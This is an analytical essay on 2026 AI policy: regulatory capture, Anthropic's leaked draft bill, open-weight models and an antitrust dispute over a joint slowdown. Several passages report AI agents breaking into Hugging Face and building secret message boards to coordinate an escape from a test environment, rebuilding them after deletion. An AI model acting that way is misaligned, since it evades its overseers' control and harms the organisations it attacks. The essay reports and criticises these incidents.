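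In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (2021), Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture deals for young technology companies in the European Union and the United States before and after the law took effect in May 2018. They used the American deals to estimate what would have happened in Europe without the law. They found that the number of European deals, the amount raised per deal and total investment all fell relative to the United States. In an early version, released in November 2018, they estimated that Europe had 17.6% fewer weekly deals and that the average deal raised 39.6% less money.

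These effects are large, but they cover only the first months. Some investors may have delayed deals until they understood the law, and the comparison assumes that European and American investment would otherwise have moved together. The study also measures investment in start-ups, not market concentration, although fewer funded start-ups today could mean fewer competitors later.

The most important difference here between the GDPR and SB 53 is whom they cover. The GDPR applies to nearly every organisation that handles the data of people in Europe, and it gives small companies only limited relief. Both studies are therefore closer to the invented example without an exemption, and they support the investors' argument against a broad AI law much better than against a narrow one.

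The vendor study still raises the problem that a safety law could favour large companies even if it exempted small ones. A hospital choosing an AI model might prefer a large lab with a published safety framework and an outside audit, even if the law required neither from a smaller developer. The start-up would then have to buy an audit to win customers. This effect is not certain, since some customers will care more about price.

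### The case that capture is likely

Even a law that begins with a fair threshold could change in the industry's favour after it passes. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench incumbents. He builds on Stigler's theory of capture, adding that agencies lack the expertise to regulate new technology alone, so they ask the companies for help. Slow procedures then make the rules hard to update.

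Dickinson would rely mainly on general law, such as liability for injuries, contract law and criminal law. No single industry can easily shape general law to suit itself, because it applies to everyone. Courts can also adapt it case by case, but they usually act after somebody has been hurt, so the difficulty with relying on liability for a catastrophe applies to his proposal too.

In a 2025 article on AI safety and regulatory capture, Metcalf argued that AI safety rules in particular are prone to capture. The worry is reasonable, because the labs know much more than any agency about their own unreleased models, and few people outside the industry can judge whether a test for dangerous abilities is a good one. An agency may hire these experts from a lab or lose its own to one. A company could then influence the standard its competitors must meet without lobbying Congress.

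The risk of regulatory capture depends on how much power a law gives officials. An official who receives a safety framework under SB 53 has little power to help one company against another. Officials who license auditors and halt models, as they could under the FRONTIER Act, have much more. Regulatory capture is therefore a better reason to worry about strict regulation than about disclosure requirements.

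Ball has said that technology firms have seldom lobbied for barriers that protect them from competitors. If he is right, the claim that Anthropic is doing so needs more evidence than a general theory of how industries behave. One partial exception is Zuckerberg's suggestion to Congress in March 2021 that platforms should keep their legal protection for users' posts only if they had adequate systems for removing illegal content. Facebook already had such a system, and critics said the change would hurt smaller platforms. Zuckerberg also suggested, however, that the standard should vary with a platform's size.

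Ball supports regulating frontier AI, but he would regulate companies instead of individual models, partly because thresholds written before 2025 missed some "reasoning" models that were plainly among the most capable. Under his plan, private bodies authorised by the government would certify labs that volunteered, and certified labs would gain protection from lawsuits over their users' misuse of models. This arrangement could itself shield large labs from competition, because they could afford certification, while a start-up that could not would remain open to lawsuits.

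### Amodei's reply

In the August 2026 exchange with Baker, Amodei answered the charge of regulatory capture largely by pointing to exemptions. He wrote that SB 53 and SB 1047 "completely exempt" companies below a certain level of revenue or training cost. He gave the SB 53 threshold as $500 million and said that Anthropic had objected to the lower threshold in SB 1047. He also cited Anthropic's support for federal testing that would be more rigorous for frontier models than for less advanced ones.

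He is right about the general direction of these policies but wrong that SB 53 completely exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. These companies must still publish a report and disclose serious incidents if they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The mistake only slightly weakens his argument, because few smaller companies have trained such a model and SB 53's fines do not apply to them, but it could matter more as training gets cheaper.

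Amodei described Anthropic as ambivalent about SB 1047, which fits its conduct at the time. In an August 2024 letter about the amended bill, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was not certain. A company that saw the bill mainly as a way to hurt start-ups would have had reason to defend a lower threshold rather than object to it.

The exemptions are weaker evidence that Anthropic is sacrificing its own interests. Its main competitors, OpenAI and Google, are far above any of the exemption thresholds and would bear much the same costs as Anthropic. Exempting a company with $20 million in revenue does Anthropic very little harm. Stricter testing at the frontier also helps a challenger only while it is behind, since it must meet the full standard once it catches up. These are sensible features of a safety law, but a self-interested lab could support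 them too.

Amodei also compares regulation to a court system, which may seem stuffy and elitist but protects vulnerable people better than mob justice does. He says that institutions at their best "vest power in ideas rather than people". In AI regulation, this would mean that a lab with friends in the White House would have to pass the same test as one without them.

The comparison with courts is a good answer to the idea that regulation always concentrates power. But courts protect people because judges have some independence, must give reasons and can be overruled on appeal. A regulator has those qualities only if a statute provides them. A draft of such a statute, written by Anthropic, became public in October.

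### The leaked draft

The draft was meant to put Anthropic's June proposal into legal language. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had modelled that proposal on how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test whether models above a compute threshold could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, whether people could lose control of the models, and whether the models could automate AI research. Private evaluators could do the testing if the government authorised and inspected them, and the law would protect developers from political favouritism.

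Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on 16 October. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the bill would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to order the block, and no other agency could suspend a model.

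Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act and found it much weaker. Both would require outside evaluators, but those under Anthropic's draft would not need a licence or have to meet any government standard. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that these evaluators would compete to offer labs the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft also clearly departs from Amodei's June essay, in which he called for the government to authorise and inspect private evaluators.

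The draft required a court order to block a model, and its rules for granting one were one-sided. The judge would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The court would also decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. The evaluator might be the only outsider who knows the model well, so the judge could have to weigh a technical danger with little help.

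Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would have displaced the state laws on frontier AI. It also would have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make it harder to restrict a dangerous model than under existing law. The Commerce Department could not have written standards for evaluators or for a safe model, so strengthening the law would have required another act of Congress.

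Hashim thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways. It had good rules on security at AI companies, and it addressed failures to contain models and the automation of AI research. He thought these improvements did not make up for the weak evaluators and the obstacles to blocking a model.

An Anthropic spokesperson first defended the draft, saying it included "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, then published a longer reply. He said congressional offices had wanted to know what Anthropic's ideas would look like as legislation, and that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. The damage threshold came from California law. Cimino said the power to halt a model was substantial and needed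 protection against abuse, but agreed that the standard must not be so high that the government could never use the power.

Cimino had compared the court process to emergency action on workplace safety and dangerous chemicals. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, a point-by-point reply, Mowshowitz (2026) argued that an accident with frontier AI might be irreversible, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards. He added that officials already do this without a proper procedure, as when they restricted Anthropic's Fable 5, and that a formal power with quick court review would be better for everyone.

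By December, Amodei was calling the draft a mistake in several respects. He said that some congressional offices had asked for language reflecting Anthropic's approach, but that his team had gone beyond its task by writing a complete document and had made the preemption language too broad. He had not read the text himself, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He also said Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed.

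His account agrees with Cimino's about who asked for the text. It fits less well with the spokesperson's defence of the draft in October, and if broad preemption was the main error, it does not explain the weak rules on evaluators. A chief executive may plausibly not read every document his lobbyists send, but congressional staff had no way of knowing that and would reasonably have taken a complete bill from Anthropic to show what it would accept.

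### Capture by weak rules

If the investors are right, a leading lab will seek strict rules because they hurt its rivals more. Most of the leaked draft instead proposes lenient ones. A start-up could buy cheap audits from unlicensed evaluators nearly as easily as Anthropic could, and a court process that makes it hard to block Anthropic's models would also protect OpenAI's and Meta's. These provisions would therefore be a poor way for Anthropic to exclude competitors.

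The exception is the compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which Sacks attacked. A low threshold has a safety rationale. Ball estimated that training methods were becoming about 400% more efficient each year. If that means a fivefold gain, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations one year could be matched with 2 × 10²⁵ the next and 4 × 10²⁴ the year after. A law aimed at dangerous abilities might therefore need a threshold well below the compute used in the largest training runs. A lower threshold would also cover more small companies, but a revenue exemption would protect them better than a higher compute threshold, which could leave dangerous models uncovered.

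The draft would have applied light duties to many developers, so Sacks and safety advocates could both be right when he called it too broad and they called it too weak. Even light duties burden a small company somewhat, but they are much less effective at suppressing competition than the licensing system that Andreessen warned about in 2023.

A company can also benefit from a weak law that replaces stronger ones. Anthropic would have exchanged three state laws, and perhaps stricter ones to come, for a federal law that officials could not tighten. This fits the definition of regulatory capture just as well as a law that keeps out competitors. The whole industry would have benefited, including companies that accuse Anthropic of capture.

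The text alone cannot establish that profit was the motive. Hashim thought the draft came from a company trying to protect itself after a capricious government had targeted it. Someone who feared political control of AI might also want a judge to approve every order, for the reasons Amodei gave when he praised courts in August. That fear explains the court process fairly well, but not why evaluators should need no licence, or why a judge should have to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it in use. A wish to keep regulation light better explains those choices, whether the people who made them were thinking of Anthropic's profits or of what Congress might pass.

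Anthropic has not achieved regulatory capture so far, since Congress has not adopted its October draft and the company began to back away from it within days. Cimino promised to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down its models. Either change would leave Anthropic open to stricter rules than the draft allowed.

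## Whether open models spread power

Zuckerberg and the investors want lawmakers to leave open models alone because they expect such models to spread power. Whether open models do so depends on what people gain when a company publishes a model's weights. Power over AI can mean having the weights, having enough computing power to run them, being able to train a successor, or deciding who can use a model and on what terms. An open release transfers some of these much more fully than others.

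| Part of power over AI | What an open release transfers | What the largest companies keep |
|---|---|---|
| Having the weights | A permanent copy of that version | The decision whether to publish the next version |
| Computing power to run them | None, but any company with enough chips can now host the model | Most of the chips and data centres |
| Training a successor | A model to modify and learn from | Training data, methods, chips and feedback from users |
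| Controlling distribution | Freedom from the developer, who can no longer cut users off or alter their copies | Popular apps, cloud services and existing customers |

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that users can run an open model privately, adapt it to a particular task and rely on it not to change. But they also need hardware to run it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, so just holding it would require 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A business or university can rent that many, but few households would. Individuals can run smaller models at home, and *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports the group's 2025 finding that these match the best models from a year or less earlier.

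Even developers run short of computing power. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it could not serve everyone who wanted to use it. *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that publishing the weights would let other organisations host the model. Users would benefit from competition among hosts, but the hosts would still need chips. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

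Training a successor is even harder. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training-data information that a standard definition of open-source AI requires. Outsiders can modify such a model or train another on its answers, but they cannot rebuild it. Control of distribution may also help a company train its next model. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could pull ahead by training directly on user feedback, which open-model developers don't get from people who run the models on their own machines.

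*Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, by David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West, published in *Nature* in 2024, makes the best-known case against treating openness as a remedy for the concentration of power in the AI industry. They examined the models, data, labour, software and computing power that AI requires, and found that openness lets outsiders inspect, reuse and extend a model but does not by itself reduce that concentration. Openness can even help a dominant company. Meta created PyTorch and Google created TensorFlow, both free software for building AI models, and the companies can easily adopt what outsiders build with these tools.

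Whittaker runs the messaging service Signal and West helps lead the AI Now Institute. Both had criticised large technology companies long before this paper. Their argument is persuasive about computing power and training, but they say less about what happens when a supplier cuts off its customers.

### The suspension of Fable 5

This happened to Anthropic's customers in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, on 9 June. Three days later, it received a government order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using them inside or outside the United States. To comply, the company disabled both models for all customers, Americans included, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Chow (2026) reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*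 that the order came from the Commerce Department.

Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern, but the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said it had seen a demonstration in which this technique was used to find a few minor, known software flaws, and that other public models could find them without the technique. Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, so its account is weak evidence that the order was unjustified. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

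The episode is strong evidence that users of a closed model depend on both its developer and the developer's government. Everyone lost access to the models within hours of one letter. The government could not have taken back downloaded copies of an open model, although it might have stopped the developer from publishing the weights.

During the suspension, on 16 June, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, which CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. A customer who had lost access to Fable 5 could switch to an open model about six months behind the frontier. But Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout, including Opus 4.6, which CAISI found similar to GLM-5.2 at cybersecurity. GLM-5.2 would have mattered much more if the order had covered everything Anthropic sold.

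### How far behind open models are

Open models can check the leading labs only if they are also nearly as capable as the labs' own models. Raschka (2026), who writes books about building language models, measured the gap in days in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* For each major open model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

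On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leading closed model, Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Ergo fits Widder, Whittaker and West's argument well because Amazon also rents out the kind of computers many of Ergo's users will need.

The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in July 2024, so open models have not steadily caught up. In *Prediction*, Dborin had forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, the day Raschka found the 93-day gap.

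Open models trail further in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, Barry used an index that combines results from several cybersecurity tests. The best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that this put it between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March, which scored 157, and GPT-5.5 from April, which scored 162. By October the best closed models scored 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

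AISI reached a similar figure in its own tests. In July it compared models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer attacks against simulated company networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on the short tasks and almost seven on the long ones. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the gap had stayed about the same since July, with Kimi K3.1 Pro matching a closed model from June on three new simulated networks.

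The true lag in general ability may be longer than Raschka's figure. Developers can train their models, deliberately or not, to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Raschka also points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI was delaying the release of its Astra model because of its hacking ability, so public rankings could not show how far ahead OpenAI was.

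### If AI speeds up AI research

A lag of a few months matters more when the leaders are improving faster. Mozilla estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind closed models in the length of software tasks they could complete, and that closed models were doubling this length every 5.5 months. Closed models could therefore complete tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). With METR's more recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the ratio would be about 2.3. If AI systems took over much of AI research and closed models began improving four times as fast as Mozilla estimated, closed models with the same 4.4-month lead could complete tasks about nine times as long.

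The lag could also grow, because a lab would use its best unreleased model for research while open developers had only what others had published or sold. Open developers could partly catch up by training on the outputs of closed models, but only after the lab had given outsiders access to those models.

Zuckerberg accepts much of this. In the August essay for Meta, he writes that a self-improving system might learn to get at least 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of computing capacity, and could then have more effective computing power than "everyone else combined". For example, if a lab owns two of the world's 100 units of computing power, a hundredfold gain in efficiency would make those two worth 200, against 98 for everyone else. With that gain, any lab that owns more than about 1% of the world's computing power would have more effective computing power than the rest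 combined. Copies of its older models would not help others much, because the lab's advantage would come from methods it had not shared.

Zuckerberg suggests that several labs might develop self-improving AI at about the same time and restrain one another. He also wants Meta and other companies to build enough computing capacity to compete at self-improvement, while giving people "the significant majority" of that capacity for their own goals. But if one lab's methods are 100 times as efficient as its rivals', a majority of the world's chips will not protect people who lack those methods. Even if companies share their methods, the balance of power still depends on the few that can afford such large data centres.

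He also writes that a self-improving AI with its own goals is not inherently harmful as long as a balance of power exists. This is circular, because he has just explained how self-improvement could destroy that balance. He thinks any lab that devotes too little computing power to self-improvement will fall behind, so competition would push each lab to take the risk he describes.

### Attack and defence

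The lag between open and closed models also gives defenders time to prepare. While only closed models have a new hacking ability, their developers can watch for misuse and give security teams early access. AISI calls this period a window for defenders to act before the same ability may become available without safeguards. A shorter lag would make open models a stronger check on a leading lab's power but leave defenders less time.

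In July 2026, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to defend itself after OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A company under attack has good reasons to run a model on its own machines. It can keep details of the break-in private, and no supplier can refuse its requests. In this case, OpenAI was a possible supplier as well as the company whose agents had carried out the attack.

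Hugging Face hosts open models for other developers, so it benefits commercially when people see them as useful for security. The case is good evidence that an open model can help in an emergency, but one incident cannot show that open models help defenders more than attackers overall. The Next Web also reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in tests by SaferAI, a safety non-profit. A model that never refuses is as useful to a criminal as to a security team in a hurry. SaferAI argued that attackers move faster than defenders.

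Developers of the Firefox browser publish the code for a security fix before most users have received the update, which gives attackers a clue to the flaw. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) describes an experiment in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six versions of Firefox, at a cost of about $1,000 each. An attacker could steal a user's files if the user just visited a malicious website.

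Zuckerberg is right that one repair can protect millions of people, but only once it reaches them. Better AI makes the delay between publishing a repair and delivering it more dangerous. Software companies could reduce that danger by delivering updates sooner, and AI may help them do so.

Lambert (2026), an advocate of open models, takes a more reassuring view of the same experiment in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He points out that finding a flaw is only one step, since a criminal must still get people to visit the website. Earlier in the autumn, he had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Claude Mythos, its most capable hacking model in April. After a wave of serious software flaws came to light in October, he largely stood by this and still thought open models provide balance, but he admitted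 that he was nervous. So far the evidence supports his prediction of an expensive struggle better than predictions of immediate disaster, although security teams were already under strain.

### Newton's objection

Even if AI is spread widely, its owners may still be unable to control it. Casey Newton, in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, criticises Zuckerberg for treating safety as a matter of who has power instead of whether people can control the systems they build. He agrees that concentrated power over AI is terrifying, but thinks the Hugging Face attack shows why giving everyone powerful AI would not be enough. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

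OpenAI's later reports showed that its agents had created secret message boards to coordinate their escape from the test environment, and had rebuilt them after the company found and deleted them. A monopoly on a finished product did not cause this failure, and if everyone had owned copies of the agents, more people would have had to contain them.

Zuckerberg responds to part of this by predicting that people will reject agents they cannot trust, so developers will have to make agents serve their users' interests before billions of people adopt them. He also expects models with different values to check one another. Customers would probably notice an assistant that often ignored their instructions, but they would be much less likely to notice one that behaved well in ordinary use and tried to escape when it had the chance. The message boards also give some reason to doubt that AI systems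 will always restrain one another, though they are weak evidence about rival companies' systems because all the agents involved belonged to OpenAI.

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to pause advanced AI development, noted that Meta's own models were among those that had recently hacked other companies (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

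Open models can still help people learn to control AI. AISI says that some safety research requires access to weights, and it does such research itself. A university that could never train a frontier model can examine an open one to look for the causes of bad behaviour. This is a strong reason to publish models whose risks are modest, but a weaker reason to publish one that may escape its tests, since researchers would be looking for the fault after other people had downloaded it. Newton complains that Zuckerberg never explains how his approach would handle a harm that society cannot learn from and correct in time, such as an engineered pandemic.

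### Meta's changing release policy

How much power open models spread also depends on whether companies keep publishing them, and Meta's policy has changed more than once. In 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future" and would keep power out of the hands of a few companies, but he said on a podcast that publishing a model might become unsafe if AI abilities changed significantly. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*).

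By August 2026 Zuckerberg was presenting wide distribution as the foundation of safety, and Meta was returning to open releases. Alongside the essay, Meta announced the open weights of Muse Glimmer, which can run on a personal computer. It also promised to publish a version of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

These positions can be consistent, since someone can support openness in general and still withhold a particular model because it is dangerous. But if Meta acted on its 2025 caution by withholding a model that led the field, it would be taking the course that Zuckerberg called the most dangerous in his 2026 essay.

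Commercial incentives may affect these decisions too. In 2024 Zuckerberg said that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue, because the company did not depend on selling access to AI models. If the planned auction of computing power becomes an important business, publishing Meta's best model would help competitors sell the same service. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agrees with Zuckerberg that open models matter, but he told Chan and Ortutay that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems, even fully open ones.

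*Manifesto Destiny* (Frazier, 2026), a sympathetic essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, doubts that Meta will follow through. Facebook started letting users vote on some of its policies in 2009 but later stopped, and Frazier thinks its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about users' posts, has largely fallen short of expectations. He advises supporters of open AI not to depend on Meta alone. People who have downloaded Muse Glimmer can keep using it if Meta changes course again, but most of them could not train its successor.

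## Whether a joint slowdown would be a cartel

Open models give customers an alternative to the leading labs but don't slow those labs down. In September 2026 the heads of several labs began to say that the whole industry should slow down. This is the hardest proposal for supporters of safety rules to defend, because an agreement among market leaders to improve their products more slowly is the kind of deal that competition law exists to prevent. Companies that must all pass the same test still compete with one another.

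### The two essays on pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that AI companies must slow how quickly they make their models more capable. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, he wrote, and progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him, and he feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

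When others proposed a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Now he thought an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

1. Each lab gives independent evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's. Anthropic promised to do this at once.
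2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the others comply.

A joint slowdown raises the question of a cartel because it involves an agreement among labs. Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked for "a narrow waiver", according to Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026). This would be an antitrust exemption, which would let competitors coordinate in ways that competition law otherwise forbids.

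Sam Altman answered two days later, welcoming the idea of federal safety requirements but saying that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chris Lehane confirmed the next day that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Altman and Amodei may have had different activities in mind, since labs can do a lot of joint safety work without agreeing on how fast to develop AI.

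*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which Amodei published at the end of November, addresses Congress rather than the labs. It outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the labs, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. The September essay described companies coordinating, with government support where the law made that difficult. The sequel summarizes the same plan as democratic governments and industry working together to govern the pace. Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

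The speed limit would make a lab wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic also delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, which is weak evidence that investors didn't think the delay would ruin the company.

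Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the sequel had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". The weak rules on evaluators in Anthropic's leaked draft bill had given Congress a reason to read the new proposals carefully.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, as illegal regardless of the justification. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", by whether the agreement harms competition more than it helps. Customers can sue for three times their losses, and the government can seek prison sentences for executives in the worst cases.

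Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so the same delay can be legal or illegal depending on how it came about. Suppose four labs each postpone a new model by three months. If each decided alone after reading about the Hugging Face attack, this is what lawyers call parallel conduct, and it is legal even if each lab guessed that the others would do the same. If the four chief executives promised one another to wait, a court could find their agreement illegal. If Congress ordered the delay, each lab is obeying a statute and needs no promise from the others. Antitrust law also generally allows competitors to lobby together for such a statute.

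Courts can infer an agreement from circumstances even if nothing was written down. A common sign is behaviour that would make no sense for a company acting alone. The labs' main argument for coordinating is that slowing down alone would put any lab at too great a disadvantage, so if they all did slow down, a plaintiff could quote that argument as evidence of a deal.

Good intentions are a poor defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court reviewed a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that stopped members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The court refused to consider this argument, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and a defendant could not argue that competition was harmful. The labs make a similar argument for a joint slowdown, that commercial rivalry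 makes them careless.

A shared safety test is easier to defend against a cartel charge than a shared limit on how fast models improve. Customers may buy more AI if they can trust a common test, and the labs still compete to offer the best model that passes it. A limit on the rate of improvement restricts what customers get, much as a limit on production would.

Courts and regulators also have a historical reason to be wary of joint projects with an admirable public purpose. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American car makers. It alleged that they had used a programme for sharing research on pollution controls to avoid competing to develop and install them, which kept a safety improvement off the road. The companies settled without admitting guilt.

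### Buist v. Anthropic

The first lawsuit came on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in northern California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, in breach of Section 1. They want to represent a wider class of customers and are asking for triple damages, an order to stop the conduct and a jury trial.

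The plaintiffs rely on press reports and executives' own statements, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". On this theory, Amodei's essay was the offer, Altman's reply was the acceptance, and Lehane then confirmed that the companies were cooperating. The plaintiffs also use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that he knew the plan was legally risky. As Stan notes, they do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, so they could win even if every executive was sincere.

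The best evidence for the cartel claim is Lehane's statement, because it shows that competitors had been working together, though not that they had agreed to slow down. His words could equally describe sharing test methods, and he did not name SpaceXAI as a participant. Altman's reply is weaker evidence because he gave no date, rate or model. A public request for a change in the law is ordinary lobbying.

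The plaintiffs would also have to show that customers lost something. Anthropic's release of a stronger model, Fable 5.2, in November makes a slowdown harder to prove, although the plaintiffs could reply that the model would have arrived sooner without the agreement. The case was two days old when Stan described it, so no judge had yet ruled on whether these statements could amount to a conspiracy.

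Even a weak lawsuit can change how companies behave. A lab's lawyers may tell its researchers to avoid legal joint work because the possible damages are large and the benefit to the company is small.

### The Banks and Schiff bill

Congress already had a proposal for an antitrust exemption, though it was not written for a slowdown. On 23 July, Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). The bill would let AI companies share information about threats and coordinate their defences against certain national security risks, according to the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026). The usual rules against price-fixing and monopolisation would still apply.

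The exemption would work as a defence in court. According to PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation, the companies would have the burden of showing that they had probably acted in good faith and only for security. The Attorney General could still ask a judge to stop them.

The senators' main worry is that China will steal American technology. One method is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, in this case collected through large numbers of accounts. Under the bill, a lab that spotted a distillation campaign could warn its competitors, and they could all block the accounts. Just Security, a journal of law and national security, cites the lack of a joint response to these campaigns as an example of how fear of antitrust law prevents useful cooperation.

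A promise to train models more slowly would be much harder to fit into this exemption. Banks presents the bill as a way to protect America's lead, and a company that relied on the exemption would have to persuade a court that slowing down was purely a security measure. Google's endorsement, published by Capitol Releases, mentions cooperation on standards and benchmarks as well as threats, but not the pace of training.

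Even this narrow bill could give the leading companies a competitive advantage. Distillation is one way smaller and open developers catch up, so a joint campaign against it might also harm legitimate rivals unless the companies limited it to foreign theft. The requirement to act only for security offers some protection against this.

The idea had support in the Senate before Amodei wrote his essay. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier that year.

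### The cartel charge

The essay made an exemption much more controversial. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law. He objected that the labs were asking for both an exemption and regulations that would keep challengers out, and said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of the combination. By October the Trump administration was calling the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 also described the exemption companies had sought from Congress and regulators as broad, whereas Amodei had called his narrow.

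Ferguson's objection to the regulations depends on whether they reach small companies, but his objection to the antitrust exemption would still apply if every start-up in the country were exempt from safety law, because four leading labs with permission to coordinate could still harm their customers.

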